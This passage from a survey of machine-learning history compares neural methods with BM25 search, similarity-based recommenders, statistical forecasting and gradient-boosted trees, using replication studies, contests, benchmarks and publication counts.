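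### BM25 after BERT

The 2019 systems were a partial switch, like the hybrid speech recognizers, because BM25 still chose the candidates. Dense retrieval uses a neural network for that step too. The network turns every document into a list of numbers in advance and turns each query into another list, and the system returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. A search for "automobile" can therefore find documents that say "car". But dense retrievers often did worse than BM25 on subjects they had not been trained on, as *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes in its review of the search methods that AI agents use.

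Many systems therefore combine BM25 with dense retrieval. Reciprocal rank fusion scores each document by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each method. A document that BM25 ranks first and the dense retriever ranks 40th gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026, while one that both rank fifth gets 2/65 = 0.031 and so ranks higher. The method comes from the 2009 paper that held the Robust04 record in Yang and colleagues' survey.

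In 2026, much of this research concerns agents, language models that run their own searches while working on a task. Standard comparisons give agents either BM25 or a dense retriever, and which works better depends on the benchmark. *SAGE* (2026) found BM25 consistently better for agents that do long research tasks, whereas BrowseComp-Plus, another benchmark, had found dense retrieval better. *SAGE* attributes part of the difference to its documents, which are longer and have more scattered evidence. In BrowseComp-Plus, the first 512 word pieces of a relevant document contain the answer for 86.5% of queries, and the dense retriever there read only the beginning of each document, which helped it skip irrelevant text.

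*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) raises Lin's objection about settings again, pointing out that earlier comparisons did not separate BM25's own limits from the effects of its configuration and of the number of results the agent received.

For code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found dense retrieval better on average but BM25 strictly better on 21% to 24% of queries. Choosing the right method for every query would have added 0.09 to NDCG@10, but none of the classifiers and language models tested could predict which method would win. For an agent fixing software, the choice of search tool made little difference. Its success at finding the right files varied by about 0.04 between tools over 96 tasks, but ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 between language models on a smaller set of tasks.

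### Recommendation

A recommender predicts which items a user will want from what all users have chosen before. Matrix factorization, the incumbent, gives user u a short list of numbers p_u and item i a list q_i, and predicts the user's interest as their product, Σ_k p_uk · q_ik. An even simpler family recommends items similar to the ones a user already has. If N_i and N_j users chose items i and j, and N_ij chose both, their similarity is

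s_ij = N_ij / (√(N_i · N_j) + h)

The setting h controls how much the program discounts similarities based on few viewers. Suppose two films have 100 viewers each, with 50 in common, and two others have 4 viewers each, with 2 in common. With h = 0, both pairs have a similarity of 0.5. With h = 100, the first pair's similarity falls to 0.25 and the second's to 0.02, so the program stops recommending films on the evidence of two people.

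One neural paper compared its network with this method without using h. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked how common such comparisons were. They searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a deep learning method for recommending a list of items. After requesting missing code and data and waiting 30 days, they could reproduce 7 of the 18. They then compared those seven with simple methods, trying 35 combinations of settings for each simple method.

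Six of the seven networks often lost to simple methods. The table gives one test for each network, chosen because a simple method did as well or better on it.

| Network | Test | Network's score | Simple method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL (2015) | Scientific papers, recall in the top 50 | 0.054 | 0.214, similar items by content |
| NeuMF (2017) | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in the top 10 | 0.712 | 0.716, linear model |
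| CVAE (2018) | Scientific papers, recall in the top 50 | 0.077 | 0.184, similar items by users and content |
| CMN (2018) | Epinions reviews, hit rate in the top 5 | 0.420 | 0.543, most popular items for everyone |
| MCRec (2018) | MovieLens 100K, precision in the top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333, similar items by users |
| SpectralCF (2018) | MovieLens 1M, recall in the top 20 | 0.184 | 0.291, random walk between users and items |
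| Mult-VAE (2018) | Netflix, NDCG in the top 100 | 0.376 | 0.375, linear model |

The networks won some other tests. NeuMF clearly beat the similarity methods on MovieLens and lost only to the linear model, and CDL and CVAE did better on some datasets when the recommendation list held 100 items or more. Mult-VAE beat all the simplest methods by 10% to 20% and roughly tied with the linear model. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran most of the networks with the settings their developers had published for the same datasets, but searched for new settings for the simple methods. They also searched for better settings for SpectralCF, because its developers had reported only one set.

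Some gains came from outright mistakes. The developers of NeuMF and MCRec chose when to stop training by the score on the test data, which meant they were tuning on that data. Suppose 30 independent runs all have a true score of 0.25 and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.01. The best of the 30 will then measure about 0.27 on average, an 8% gain from chance alone. SpectralCF's lead on MovieLens came from its published train-test split, which put far too many popular items in the test set. On a random split, it scored slightly below recommending the most popular items to everyone.

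NeuMF then became a baseline for later papers, so researchers could beat a neural method without beating a linear one. These papers used over 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers, and no yearly contest had everyone test on the same data. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), a longer study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, much the same group, reached the same result for 11 of 12 reproducible networks. In 2020 Steffen Rendle and colleagues at Google retested NeuMF's central idea, which was to replace the dot product in matrix factorization with a neural network, and found that a carefully tuned dot product did better.

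The academic datasets were small, often a few hundred thousand interactions, while the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ended in 2009, had used 100 million ratings. Large companies had far more data and adopted deep learning sooner. In 2016, YouTube described a recommender with two deep networks, one that picked a few hundred videos out of millions and one that ranked them. The networks used search history, location and the age of each video as well as viewing history.

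That difference in inputs probably explains much of the disagreement between companies and academic replications. Harald Steck and colleagues at Netflix wrote in 2021 that deep networks at first gave them no significant improvement over well-tuned older methods. The networks did better only after the team added many different kinds of input. The replications mostly tested the task the older methods were designed for, filling in a table of users and items.

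### The forecasting contests

Forecasting had public contests, and the entrants could not see the answers. The incumbents are formulas that a program fits to each series separately. The simplest form of exponential smoothing keeps a running level,

ℓ_t = α · y_t + (1 − α) · ℓ_{t−1}

where y_t is the latest value and α sets how fast the level follows it. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA, the other standard family, predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors. Five years of monthly data give only 60 points, which is enough to fit a formula with a handful of settings but nowhere near enough to train a deep network.

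The M4 contest of 2018 had 100,000 series, mostly business and economic data. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, trained one network on many series at once to make up for the limited data in each series. His hybrid model used exponential smoothing to estimate each series's level and seasonal pattern, and a recurrent network shared between series to predict what remained. It was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three smoothing formulas. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat that benchmark. The runner-up, FFORMA, used learned weights to combine the forecasts of standard statistical methods.

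Entrants in the M5 competition in 2020 forecast daily sales of products in Walmart stores, and they also got prices and a calendar of events. The winner averaged several models built from gradient-boosted trees and was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark. An average of 43 neural networks came third. Statistical methods therefore lost clearly in both competitions, but the M4 winner was a hybrid that included a statistical method, and the M5 winner was not neural.

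### Pretrained forecasters and the argument about them

From 2023, developers took an approach that had worked for language and applied it to forecasting. They trained a large network on millions of series, then used it to forecast new ones without further training. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared benchmark that Salesforce built for these models. It has 23 datasets with 144,000 series, combined into 97 tests of different lengths. The benchmark ranks each method on every test and averages the ranks, so a lower average is better.

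| Average rank by length of forecast | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.9 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| PatchTST, a transformer trained on each dataset | 6.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Best pretrained model (a version of Moirai each time) | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| TimesFM, Google's pretrained model | 6.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 |

Both kinds of network were well ahead of ARIMA here. Pretrained models led only on short forecasts. TimesFM and a similar model, Chronos, produce a long forecast in pieces and treat each piece as data when predicting the next, so errors build up.

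These scores have a flaw that M4 and M5 did not have, because a pretrained model may have seen the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the 401 datasets behind 22 models. Only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. A dataset on Australian electricity demand was used to train some models and as supposedly unseen test data for others. Keeping exact copies of the test data out of training is not enough, because a model trained on German share prices through the crash of 2020 has learned something about American share prices in the same months. Meyer and colleagues also cite a comparison in which 46% of the models could have come out best if four test sets were hand-picked.

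Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026 and reported that it was the top pretrained model on three public benchmarks. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested it in ways that reduce leakage. First they generated 7,200 new series from nine known formulas and forecast 12 steps ahead. Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods won overall. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given kind of series, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on at least one kind. But on seasonal series with four or more yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. At longer range TimesFM-3 could fail badly. For one kind of series that had levelled off near 200, it forecast a fall to 128 over 48 steps.

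They then compared the modern models with the original 2018 entries on 1,000 monthly series from M4. An error of 1 means a model did as well as a simple seasonal benchmark.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| FFORMA, M4 runner-up | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid, M4 winner | 0.848 |
| TiRex, pretrained | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3, pretrained | 0.862 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.868 |
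| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much, since the M4 entries' scores on this sample differ from their scores on all the monthly series by up to 0.03. The pretrained models may also have seen some of this data in training. In a cleaner test, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540, against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, though the difference could be due to chance.

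Pretraining helps most when the history is short. When the M4 series were cut to their last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had an error of 1.046, compared with 1.096 for the average of classical methods, on a scale where repeating last year's values gets about 1.3. With the full history, they tied at 0.929. In translation, by contrast, the neural system needed far more text than the older one before it took the lead. A pretrained forecaster has already learned from other series, so it has the advantage when the new series is too short to fit a formula.

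Neural networks did better in other tests in 2026. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) altered the trends, seasons and other features of existing benchmark data so that no model could have memorised the test. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate of seven pretrained models on at least five of eight features in every set. However, the comparison included only four classical methods, all very simple, such as repeating the last value, so it does not show whether a tuned ARIMA or a combination would have been as accurate.

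Live benchmarks remove both leakage and hand-picked data by collecting forecasts before the outcomes occur. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for 186 energy series and *Impermanent* (2026) for activity on GitHub. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), another live benchmark, a pretrained model came first on every measure for forecasts of 7, 24 and 60 steps. At 72 steps a pretrained model, Moirai, again had the smallest squared errors, but ARIMA came fifth of twelve, ahead of Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM.

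## Tabular prediction

Much of the data in businesses, hospitals and laboratories is stored in tables, with one row per customer, patient or sample and one column per measurement. Tabular prediction means filling in one column from the others. Gradient-boosted trees were the usual method for about two decades. Deep learning had taken over image recognition and translation by 2017, but it did not clearly beat well-tuned trees on tables until 2025. The networks that did so are pretrained on millions of artificial tables, then predict on a new table without training on it. By late 2026 they led the main benchmarks, though not on every kind of table. There is much less evidence about which methods people use in practice.

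### How boosted trees work

A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions about single columns and gives every row in a group the same number. Boosting, which Jerome Friedman described in 2001, adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x)

Here F_m is the prediction after m trees, h_m is the newest tree, and η sets how much of it to add. An invented example with four flats and η = 1 shows two steps.

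| Flat | Size | Balcony | Rent | Error at the start | Error after tree 1 | Error after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m² | no | 400 | −300 | −50 | 0 |
| B | 50 m² | yes | 500 | −200 | +50 | 0 |
| C | 70 m² | no | 900 | +200 | −50 | 0 |
| D | 90 m² | yes | 1,000 | +300 | +50 | 0 |

The starting prediction is the average rent, 700. The program tries every way of splitting every column and keeps the split that most reduces the sum of squared errors. Splitting at 60 m² reduces it from 260,000 to 10,000, while splitting by balcony reduces it only to 250,000. Tree 1 therefore subtracts 250 for flats under 60 m² and adds 250 for the rest. The balcony explains the remaining errors, so tree 2 adds 50 for flats with one and subtracts 50 for flats without. For a new flat of 65 m² with no balcony, the model predicts 700 + 250 − 50 = 900.

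A model that fits four rows perfectly has usually memorized chance patterns. Real programs therefore add only a fraction of each tree's prediction, often a tenth, and use hundreds of trees with several splits each. The best-known programs, XGBoost (2016), LightGBM (2017) and CatBoost (2018), are all free.

### Why tables are hard for neural networks

Convolutional networks work well on photographs because an edge looks the same wherever it appears. Tables have no such structure. Their columns can be in any order, and each has its own meaning and unit, such as an age in years, a postcode or a diagnosis code. Some columns carry no information about the target. The target may also jump at a threshold, for example when a discount starts at age 65. Decision trees handle all of this easily because each split uses one column, is unaffected by that column's scale, and can make a sharp cut at any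 value.

Many tables also have only a few hundred or a few thousand rows. Object detection had overcome a similar shortage of data by reusing features from networks trained on ImageNet, but tables had no equivalent, because the columns of a loan table have little in common with those of a blood test.

### The case for trees, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Amitai Armon of Intel tested four recent networks for tables against XGBoost on 11 datasets. Nine of the datasets came from the papers that introduced three of the networks, and the other two were new to all four. They tuned each model automatically for about 1,000 steps per dataset. The networks did well mainly on the datasets from their own papers. On the others, XGBoost's errors averaged about 3% above the best result, compared with 8% to 14% for the networks. This resembles the weak-baseline problem in search and recommendation,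 except that the favourable choice was of datasets instead of settings.

Later networks outperform the four that Shwartz-Ziv and Armon tested. RealMLP, published in 2024, is a plain multilayer network with carefully chosen defaults. It now ranks above XGBoost on the main benchmarks when both are tuned.

In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree-based models with deep learning on 45 tabular datasets. They limited training sets to 10,000 rows in their main tests and used about 20,000 hours of computing for random searches over model settings. The tree-based models performed better with every tuning budget tried, and the researchers ran three experiments to investigate why.

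- They smoothed the training targets, replacing each with a weighted average of its neighbours' targets. The trees lost much accuracy and the networks hardly any, which suggests that trees had been fitting irregular patterns that the networks missed.
- They removed uninformative columns, which narrowed the gap between trees and a plain network, and added random ones, which widened it.
- They rotated the data, replacing the columns with mixtures such as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × income. A rotation loses no information, because anyone who knows it can undo it. But a question about one column no longer isolates one meaningful quantity, and after rotation the networks beat the trees.

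The third result is the most informative. A plain network begins by mixing all its inputs, so it learns equally well from rotated and unrotated data. It therefore can't benefit from the fact that each column in a real table has its own meaning, and it needs more rows to learn which columns to ignore.

Pretraining has since overtaken this study. Pretrained networks now lead by their widest margins on tables with up to 10,000 rows, the range the study examined most closely. But the weakness it found has not entirely gone away. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) added up to several hundred useless columns to a task with three useful ones, and the accuracy of one leading pretrained network, TabICLv2, fell well below that of another.

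In the largest of the three studies, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues (2023) ran 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets, with up to 30 settings per algorithm. On many datasets, either the best tree model and the best network performed about equally well, or lightly tuning the trees mattered more than choosing between trees and networks. Trees tended to do better on large tables and on tables with skewed or otherwise irregular columns. The early pretrained network TabPFN outperformed all the other algorithms on average, although it could use at most about 3,000 training rows.

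That rule about irregular tables has held up only as a tendency. Herre and colleagues found that none of the hundreds of properties they computed for the 51 tables of a newer, hand-checked benchmark was reliably associated with whether trees or networks won, though they concede that 51 tables may be too few to reveal such a pattern. Across 1,815 tables, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did find higher average skew where trees won (0.80) than where networks won (0.65). The difference is statistically reliable but too small to predict which method will do better on a particular table, so it is safer to try both.

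### A network trained on invented tables

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues at Freiburg published in 2022, gets around the shortage of transferable data by learning a general procedure for prediction. Its successors, usually called tabular foundation models, work similarly.

Pretraining starts with a program that generates artificial tables. It draws a random graph of causes and effects, then computes each node's values from its parents' values with a randomly chosen function. Some nodes become columns, one becomes the target, and the rest stay hidden. Nvidia's version, described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026), draws the functions from eight families, including small neural networks and tree ensembles. It also adds measurement noise, and about a quarter of its tables have missing values. If a small tree ensemble predicts the target no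 better than guessing the average, the program discards the table and generates another.

The network then sees an invented table in which some rows have lost their labels, and it has to predict them. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, write the training objective as

L(θ) = E_D [ −log q_θ(y_test | x_test, D_train) ]

D is a table drawn at random, D_train is its labelled part, and q_θ is the probability that the network gives to the true label y_test of a row x_test. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The network can only make the average loss small over tens of millions of different tables by learning to infer, from the labelled rows alone, how the columns relate to the target. TabICLv2 trained on about 35 million tables, and the 2025 version of TabPFN on about 130 million.

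After that the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table, and the network takes in the labelled rows and predicts the others in one pass. In Kumo Tabular, the first layers use attention within columns and within rows to compress each row into one vector. Later layers let every unlabelled row draw on the labelled ones, much as a translation network's decoder draws on the source words. In the flats example, the network would give most weight to flats that resemble the new one in the columns that matter, and it would infer from the table which columns those are. The user no longer has to train a model on the data or run a long search for settings.

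### Rows, columns and the cost of attention

In the core of such a network, every labelled row attends to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of rows. A table with 1,000 rows has a million pairs, and one with a million rows has a trillion. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* that predicting a single new row also means consulting all the stored rows. A trained set of trees, by contrast, takes the same time however many rows it learned from. They tried several designs that need less computation because they compress the table into a summary of fixed size. Ordinary attention was still the most accurate, and the recurrent designs got worse on tables more than two to four times as long as those in pretraining.

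Long tables also dilute attention. Suppose one relevant labelled row scores 5 and all the others score 0. The relevant row gets a weight of about 0.13 among 1,000 rows, but only 0.0015 among 100,000. TabICLv2 counters this by multiplying the scores by a learned factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of rows. In a small test with one relevant example hidden among 15,000 distracting ones, the network still got every answer right with this correction, but not without it. TabICLv2 can process a table of a million rows and 500 columns in 450 seconds, using less than 50 gigabytes of graphics memory.

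The recommended limits of successive TabPFN versions show how fast the range grew.

| Version | Published | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The first version of TabPFN handled only numbers, with no missing values, and could predict only categories. TabPFN v2, described by Hollmann and colleagues in *Nature*, accepted ordinary messy tables and could also predict quantities. On classification tables within its limits, it took 2.8 seconds on average to beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours.

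TabPFN-2.5 extended the lead to larger tables. Prior Labs, the company that TabPFN's creators founded, reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that one pass of the model beat tuned trees on a public benchmark and matched AutoGluon, which spent four hours tuning and combining many models. The company also reports that the model beat XGBoost on every classification table with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, but this is a weaker comparison because XGBoost ran on its default settings.

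TabICLv2 followed in February 2026, with published code for every step. Without tuning, it scored above a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 that had also trained on real tables. Each of its two models needed only about 25 days of computing on a single graphics processor to train. By autumn, Google, Nvidia, Amazon, the Korean company LG and several start-ups had competing models.

### Three benchmarks, three verdicts

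Three large comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the new networks have won.

TabArena is the benchmark that model developers cite most. *TabArena* (2025) introduced it as a ranking that its organisers would keep updating, based on 51 hand-picked tables of up to 150,000 rows each. At launch, tree-based models still performed strongly, and pretrained networks led mainly on small tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, which uses the same software on 142 tables, many of them chosen to be harder.

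Both benchmarks use Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 ratings shown below. The two columns start from different reference points, so ratings can be compared only within a column. "Tuned" means that the program averages many tuned versions of the model.

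| Method | Type | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular, largest version | Pretrained | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 1,626 | 1,233 |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Network trained on each table | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
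| XGBoost, tuned | Trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

On TabArena, the best pretrained networks are about 540 points ahead of the best trees, equivalent to winning about 96% of comparisons. Kumo Tabular and LimiX-2 are tied for first place, with Kumo Tabular winning 49% of their direct comparisons, though Qu and colleagues at Nvidia measured Kumo Tabular as 36 times faster at predicting. The order changes quickly. On 14 September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place on TabArena, but by 19 October Kumo Tabular and LimiX-2 were both well ahead of that model's standard version.

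Kumo Tabular's lead over LightGBM shrinks to about 280 points on BeyondArena, which still means winning five comparisons in six. The models available when the benchmark came out did much worse. *Beyond IID* found pretrained networks significantly better than everything else on half of the tables and level with the best on another 20%. Tuned trees or conventionally trained networks clearly won on the other 42 tables.

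OmniTabBench gives the most even result. Jiang and colleagues gathered 3,030 tables from public collections and ran tree-based models, conventional networks and TabPFN v2 on the 1,815 that were small enough for TabPFN. The best tree-based model came first on 31.6% of them, the best conventional network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%, so they conclude that there is no dominant winner.

### Where the disagreement comes from

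Much of the OmniTabBench result follows from its scoring. On each table, Jiang and colleagues compared TabPFN, a single entry, with the best of three tree programs and the best of at least three conventional networks, picked by their scores on the test data. If all the models had been equally good, TabPFN would have won about one table in seven or eight, so winning more than a third is a strong showing. It also had the best average rank of any single model. The version tested was from January 2025, several generations behind those at the top of the TabArena ranking.

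The choice of tables matters at least as much. Jiang and colleagues used a language model and fixed rules to filter 8,558 candidates, which yields a large collection but lets poor tables through. BeyondArena used manual checks and kept 142 of 1,128 candidates, rejecting most of the rest as duplicates, artificial data, or data not meant for prediction. Rankings based on few tables depend heavily on chance. When Jiang and colleagues drew random subsets of fewer than 50 tables, the rankings varied so much that a tree-based model or a conventional network sometimes came first.

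How a benchmark splits each table into training and test rows can matter even more. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same payment records. The one investigating past fraud can test on randomly chosen rows, but the one who has to stop fraud as it happens must test on rows later than all the training rows. In a grouped split, the test rows come from a hospital or country that never appears in the training data. A random split would include rows from every hospital in the training data, which makes the task easier. BeyondArena has 103 tables with random splits, 21 with splits by time and 18 with grouped splits, while TabArena uses only random splits.

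When *Beyond IID* accounted for the overlap between table size and other properties, only having more than 100,000 rows and having grouped splits still predicted weak performance by the older pretrained networks. Their apparent weakness on other kinds of table, including tables split by time and tables with many columns, was mostly an effect of size. Of the tables split by time, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, against 8% of the others. Part of the weakness on grouped splits may come from the benchmark's data preparation, which removes the column that names the group in some tables. TabPFN-2.6 did considerably better without that step, and Prior Labs left the column in when it tested TabPFN-3.5.

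Large tables are still a problem for these models, though less so than before. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best older methods on grouped and time-split tables with up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional networks remain ahead on larger ones. Kumo Tabular also ranks lowest on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Its pretraining tables had at most 60,000 rows, and by default it uses no more than 200,000 rows of a larger table at a time. A model that accepts a million rows may therefore not use them well.

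*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on medical tables about diabetes (0.842 to 0.828), heart disease and breast cancer, but XGBoost was ahead on tables from two large intensive-care databases (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759).

Time budgets can also favor either pretrained networks or older methods. On BeyondArena, TabPFN-3 led LightGBM by 243 points when LightGBM used its default settings, but by only 83 when LightGBM was tuned and averaged, so studies that skip tuning overstate the pretrained networks' lead. *Beyond IID* tried only 25 settings for each older method, against 200 on TabArena, so it probably understates how well tree methods can perform. Time limits can lower a pretrained network's score, because the benchmark gives any model that cannot finish a table the score of a default random forest, an older tree method. This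 may explain part of LimiX-2's drop between the two rankings.

Nearly everyone who produced these results has a stake in them. Several contributors to *Beyond IID* work for Prior Labs, and others built TabICLv2 and RealMLP. Its main finding is unfavorable to pretrained models, including some of the contributors' own, which makes it more credible. The companies that made TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo Tabular reported the results for those models, but they used public benchmarks that others can rerun.

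On tables with up to about 100,000 rows, the newest pretrained networks beat tuned tree models by a wide margin when the test data resemble the training data. On larger tables, networks trained separately on each table perform best on average, though tree models do almost as well.

### What people use

For years, evidence from contests and surveys favoured tree-based methods as clearly as benchmarks did. Of the 29 winning solutions published on the contest site Kaggle's blog in 2015, 17 used the gradient-boosted tree library XGBoost, according to its creators, Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin. In Kaggle's 2020 survey of working data scientists, about 61% used gradient boosting and 43% used convolutional networks. Tree-based methods also won the M5 sales-forecasting contest that year.

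Figures on the use of pretrained networks come mainly from the companies that make them. By November 2025, Prior Labs counted more than 2 million downloads of TabPFN and 100 published applications. The downloads include automatic installations and people who tried the program once. More than 50 of the applications were in health care and the life sciences, where tables are often small, and only three were in finance. The company attributes the low number in finance to secrecy and says it sees strong commercial interest there. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* counts about a dozen firms building such models, including Microsoft, Amazon and SAP, but this reflects what suppliers expect to sell and is weak evidence of how much customers use the models.

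Speed is a clear obstacle for pretrained networks. According to Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, a system that checks card payments for fraud has to answer in under 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest pretrained network they tested took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on a single ordinary core. The newest models reduce the delay by storing the results for the training rows, but they still have to consult those results for each prediction.

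One way around the problem is distillation. The pretrained network labels the training data with its probabilities, and boosted trees learn to reproduce them. If the network labeled rows whose answers it had already seen, it would repeat those answers with near certainty and the trees would learn nothing new. Tanna and colleagues therefore split each table into five parts and had the network label each part using only the other four. They tested the method on 153 classification tables and scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

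| Model | Average AUC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, the teacher | 0.908 | 151 ms, graphics processor |
| XGBoost trained on TabICLv2's output | 0.882 | 1.9 ms, one ordinary core |
| CatBoost trained normally | 0.876 | 1.2 ms, one ordinary core |

Tanna and colleagues emphasize that the distilled trees keep 96.5% of the teacher's AUC, but any decent model would get most of that figure. The teacher leads ordinary CatBoost by 0.032, and the distilled trees keep 0.006 of that lead, less than a fifth. They beat CatBoost on 51% of the tables. The researchers call CatBoost tuned in their summary, but they describe running it with fixed settings and no tuning for individual tables. Tuning might well close a gap this small. The distilled trees' gain over CatBoost was larger on tables with 21 columns or fewer (0.011) than on wider ones (0.001). On one table with 1,558 columns, the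 teacher trailed CatBoost, and the distilled trees did worse than both.

Prior Labs sells its own distillation program, which converts TabPFN into decision trees or a small neural network. It recommends the program to firms whose systems or regulators make it hard to change model types. Distillation preserves even more of the old system than hybrid speech recognizers did, because a company can use a neural network to build its model and still run only trees.

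### Dating the switch

The original TabPFN, from 2022, was the first competitive result in the line of work that led to the win. On small numerical tables, it beat boosted trees and matched automated systems given up to an hour of tuning. Papers on earlier networks had also reported wins over trees, but Shwartz-Ziv and Armon's tests show why those results should be discounted.

Deep learning first clearly beat older methods on tabular data in 2025, in January for tables with up to 10,000 rows and in November for the larger tables in TabArena. Pretrained networks have not yet had a clear win on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Conventional networks lead there, but by a modest margin and only after heavy tuning.

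No evidence shows that neural networks are used for most tabular work. Pretrained networks hold the top places on TabArena, but a leaderboard does not measure what analysts use. Production use has probably begun, since Prior Labs described commercial use in 2025, but the published cases are individual projects and do not show large companies replacing their tree-based models. In image classification and translation, neural networks went from a clear win to a majority of contest entries in about a year. In tabular prediction, almost two years have passed since their clear win on small tables, and the length of the adoption lag is still unknown.

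## What publication records show about who switched

Papers are better evidence of when a whole field changed than contest entries are, and their author names can be used to track individual researchers. But papers are not labeled by method, so every count depends on a rule for recognizing deep learning in the text.

### Counting papers by subject

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, selected about 134,000 papers in computer science and statistical machine learning from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. They found about 90% of these papers in a database of published work. A program then grouped words that tend to occur together in the abstracts into 28 topics, two of which contained terms such as "neural network" and "convolutional neural networks".

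Each word i has a weight T_i in its topic, and an abstract's score is the sum of the weights of the topic words it contains:

S = Σ_i T_i · δ_i

where δ_i is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not. A paper counts as deep learning if its score in either topic is at least half of that topic's largest weight. Suppose "neural network" weighs 0.8 and "convolutional" 0.3, so that the bar is 0.4. An abstract that contains only "convolutional" fails, while one that mentions neural networks once, in any connection, passes. The rule found about 15,000 deep learning papers, and a stricter version found only 1,604. Klinger and colleagues looked at random samples from both sets, judged them similarly relevant and kept the larger one.

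By this measure, deep learning accounted for 3% of the papers before 2012 and 15% afterwards. The 15% is an average over years when the share was still rising, so the share in the latest years must have been higher. The rise was steepest in computer vision and in subjects that develop learning methods, such as machine learning and neural networks. Nearly all of the 35 largest computer science subjects gained, but those that neither work with images, text or sound nor develop learning methods generally gained less.

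These subject figures overlap because a paper counts under every subject its authors chose, and deep learning papers had 2.8 subjects on average. One paper on image recognition may therefore raise the share in vision, machine learning and artificial intelligence at once, which makes it look as if more communities switched than did.

*Citations Are Late* (2026) covers computer vision papers on arXiv from 2010 to 2019. Over that period, the share using hand-built features fell from 45% to 1%, and the share using deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. The study finds that papers began to dispute the need for hand-built features in the first quarter of 2013, a few months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Citation measures of how far a paper displaces earlier work show such changes much later. The one used for comparison needs five years of citations, so it could not show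 AlexNet's effect before the end of 2017.

### Beyond computer science

Bianchini and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of journal and conference papers from all fields, for uses of deep learning in other sciences. To choose search terms, they trained a program on 197,439 arXiv abstracts to group terms that appear in similar contexts, and kept 30 from the group around "deep learning". The search returned 260,459 publications from 1990 to 2018.

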